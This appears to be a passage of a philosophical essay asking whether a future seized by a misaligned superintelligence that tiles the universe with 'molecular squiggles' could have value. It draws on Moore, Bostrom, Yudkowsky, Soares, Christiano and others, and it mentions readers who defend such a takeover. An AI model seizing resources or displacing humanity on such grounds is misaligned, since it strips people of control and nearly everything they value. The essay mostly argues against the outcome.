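Whether any of these goods matters without a conscious mind is an older question. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that no one could ever see, one very beautiful and the other a heap of filth. He thought it better that the beautiful world exist. But he also thought that unseen beauty has very little value compared with the enjoyment of beauty, and in a later book he held that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some consciousness.

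In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a less static future, in which a society has structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today and is full of economic and technological marvels, but contains nobody who is conscious or whose welfare matters. He calls it "a Disneyland without children". The image is persuasive for things like roller coasters, which people build for somebody to enjoy, but less so for knowledge or culture, which some people value for their own sake.

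Soares is one of those who hesitate. He thinks people might, on reflection, prefer sharing the universe with a species of unfeeling crystals to being alone in it, if the crystals had an amazing history, a strange culture and interesting conversation. But he is drawn mostly to the variety and the company, and a squiggle universe offers neither.

One reader of Christiano defended the paperclip universe more directly. He didn't want to become paperclips, but he thought there were worse ways for humanity to end, because we would at least have left a permanent mark on the cosmos and the machine would flourish. Another reader was baffled that anybody could value a mark nobody would see. The defender's view isn't incoherent, since people carve their names on rocks that they expect to outlast everyone who knew them. But it gives no special reason to want squiggles, since a large crater would also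 be a permanent mark.

### How much of human value has to survive

A supporter of squiggles may reply that all these lists are too narrow because humans wrote them. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply in the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, where an imaginary critic describes a galactic civilisation of agents who are nothing like humans but find great interest in their own goals. Yudkowsky does not object to such a civilisation. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. The critic's strange beings are still curious and enjoy their lives, so they already share a good deal with people.

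Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks value is fragile because it has several parts, and losing just one can ruin the whole. Elsewhere he compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90 per cent similar to him.

*On the fragility of values* argues that this is true of mistakes in defining values, but not of additions to values that somebody has already defined correctly. Suppose U scores every future correctly, and W adds between 0 and 1 point for squiggles. Let A be the best future according to U, and let B be the future that a machine maximising W + U would choose. Since B scores at least as high as A on the combined measure,

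U(A) − U(B) ≤ W(B) − W(A) ≤ 1

So the taste for squiggles lowers the value of the future by at most one point on the correct measure, which is trivial if a good future is worth a million points. Leaving something out is more dangerous. Suppose a future is only as good as its lowest score for joy, freedom and friendship. A machine that maximises the lower of joy and friendship has no reason to provide any freedom, so it may create a future worth nothing.

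A critic of this argument replied that a thing can be plentiful even if nobody is trying to maximise it. People today aren't trying to maximise carbon dioxide, yet they produce a great deal of it. The critic also suspected that people value autonomy only as a means to other things, so leaving it out of a list of final goals would make no difference. The critic is right that things a machine doesn't aim at won't necessarily disappear. But carbon dioxide is plentiful because it is a by-product of things people want. Joy and friendship would survive in a squiggle universe only if they were by-products of making squiggles, and it is hard to see why they would be.

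Other critics doubt that machines will have such empty goals. Barnett suspects that many people expect little value from unaligned AI because they picture a paperclip maximiser, when real systems may be quite different. That may well be true, but it is an objection to the forecast and gives no reason to think squiggles would be more valuable.

### Soares's scale of outcomes

In 2022 Soares sorted possible futures into seven grades, which he had worked out with his colleague Rob Bensinger, and estimated how likely each grade was in several scenarios. The table gives his odds, converted into percentages, for the scenario in which humans somehow never build a superintelligence. The first column of figures applies if humans keep control of their part of the universe. The second factors in an 80 per cent chance that aliens, or a machine built by aliens, take it from them.

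| Grade | What it means | Humans keep control | Allowing for aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | At least as good as filling the available universe with glorious human civilisations | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with typical, fairly happy lives of 2022 | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious meh | No worse than an empty universe, with a lot of experience | 7% | 15% |
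| Unconscious meh | No worse than an empty universe, with little or no experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | about 0% | about 0% |

Soares calls these numbers rough and unstable, and someone who thinks aliens are rare would reject the last column. His example of "unconscious meh" is a universe tiled with molecular squiggles. Allowing for aliens raises the probability of this grade from 7 to 42 per cent, making it the most likely, but he doesn't rank it any higher. He grades a future by what it contains, such as whether anyone lives in it and how good their lives are, not by how likely it is.

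He is even more pessimistic about a misaligned superintelligence built by humans, which he expects to produce "a wasteland of molecular squiggles" by default. He presents this prediction as a reason to prevent that outcome.

### Whose interests count and whose goals succeed

In 2018, Christiano asked when an unaligned AI, one that isn't trying to do what people want, would be morally valuable. He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, a good successor must be worth at least 0.9.

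Some AIs might meet this standard. Christiano imagines people simulating the evolution of a whole civilisation and then giving it control of the real world. He admits the plan is wildly impractical. But if every civilisation in the universe did the same, they would in effect swap places, and that seems better than each running a 10 per cent risk of extinction. He is also drawn to the golden rule, since people in the simulated civilisation's position would want others to give them a chance. To protect this arrangement from cheats, he would hand over control only to civilisations that would do the same for others. A squiggle maximiser would fail this test because it would keep every planet it was given.

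Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs pursuing their own goals would recover about a quarter of the value people lose by failing to build aligned ones. He said that more thought might lower the figure to zero or raise it above 90 per cent. Even if an unaligned AI was probably a good successor, he would prefer an aligned one, because people could then take longer to decide what they wanted before doing anything irreversible.

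He also argues that an AI may be able to suffer, so that people ought to treat it well, without having goals that anyone should be glad to see it achieve. People who sympathise with it tend to confuse the two. He compares such an AI to an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the galaxy, maximising something like profit. If engineers had made it seem more human than humans do, anyone who objected to its plans might look like a monster. The same distinction applies to people, since a prisoner has a right to food and medical care even if nobody should help him commit another robbery.

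Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid mistreating them while also preventing unaligned ones from threatening humanity. If a squiggle maximiser has interests, altering its goals or switching it off may harm it. People would need a good reason to do either, though the survival of everyone else seems good enough.

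Experts surveyed in 2025 disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives on balance, but leaned slightly towards thinking they would. Some expected designers to aim for well-being, while others feared neglect and suffering during training. Most doubted that minds with more than a thousand times the human capacity for welfare would contribute much to the total within the first ten years.

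### Good, better and wrong

On the most generous assumptions, the maximiser is conscious, blissfully happy and enormously important. Its universe may then be good, but people would still need to compare it with the alternatives. Shulman and Bostrom consider three ways of dividing resources between humans and digital minds that benefit from them far more efficiently: everything to humans, everything to the digital minds, or 99.99 per cent to the digital minds and the rest to humans. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, the third option is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. It may also be over 90 per cent as good as possible for humans, because even a ten-thousandth of such wealth would be astronomical. A maximiser that takes the last ten-thousandth therefore adds very little to total welfare and deprives people of nearly everything.

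Probabilities matter when somebody has to choose. If a project has a 0.7 chance of producing a future worth 10 and a 0.3 chance of one worth 100, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37. Raising the first probability to 0.9 lowers the expected value to 19, because the likelier future is the worse one, but that future is still worth 10. Winning against long odds can be more admirable than winning easily, but people admire the difficulty, so a nearly certain conquest by an unopposed machine would earn the least credit.

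A good outcome can also result from wrongdoing. Some philosophers hold that morality is about making existing people happy, not creating new happy people, so nobody has a duty to create a blissful maximiser, least of all at the expense of those who already exist. Many others think a good enough future could be worth creating, but that it would be wrong to kill people or take what belongs to them to bring it about. Sutton's wish that any succession be voluntary reflects a similar concern. If a city demolishes homes without their owners' consent to build an excellent hospital, the hospital may save many lives, but the families still have a complaint against the city.
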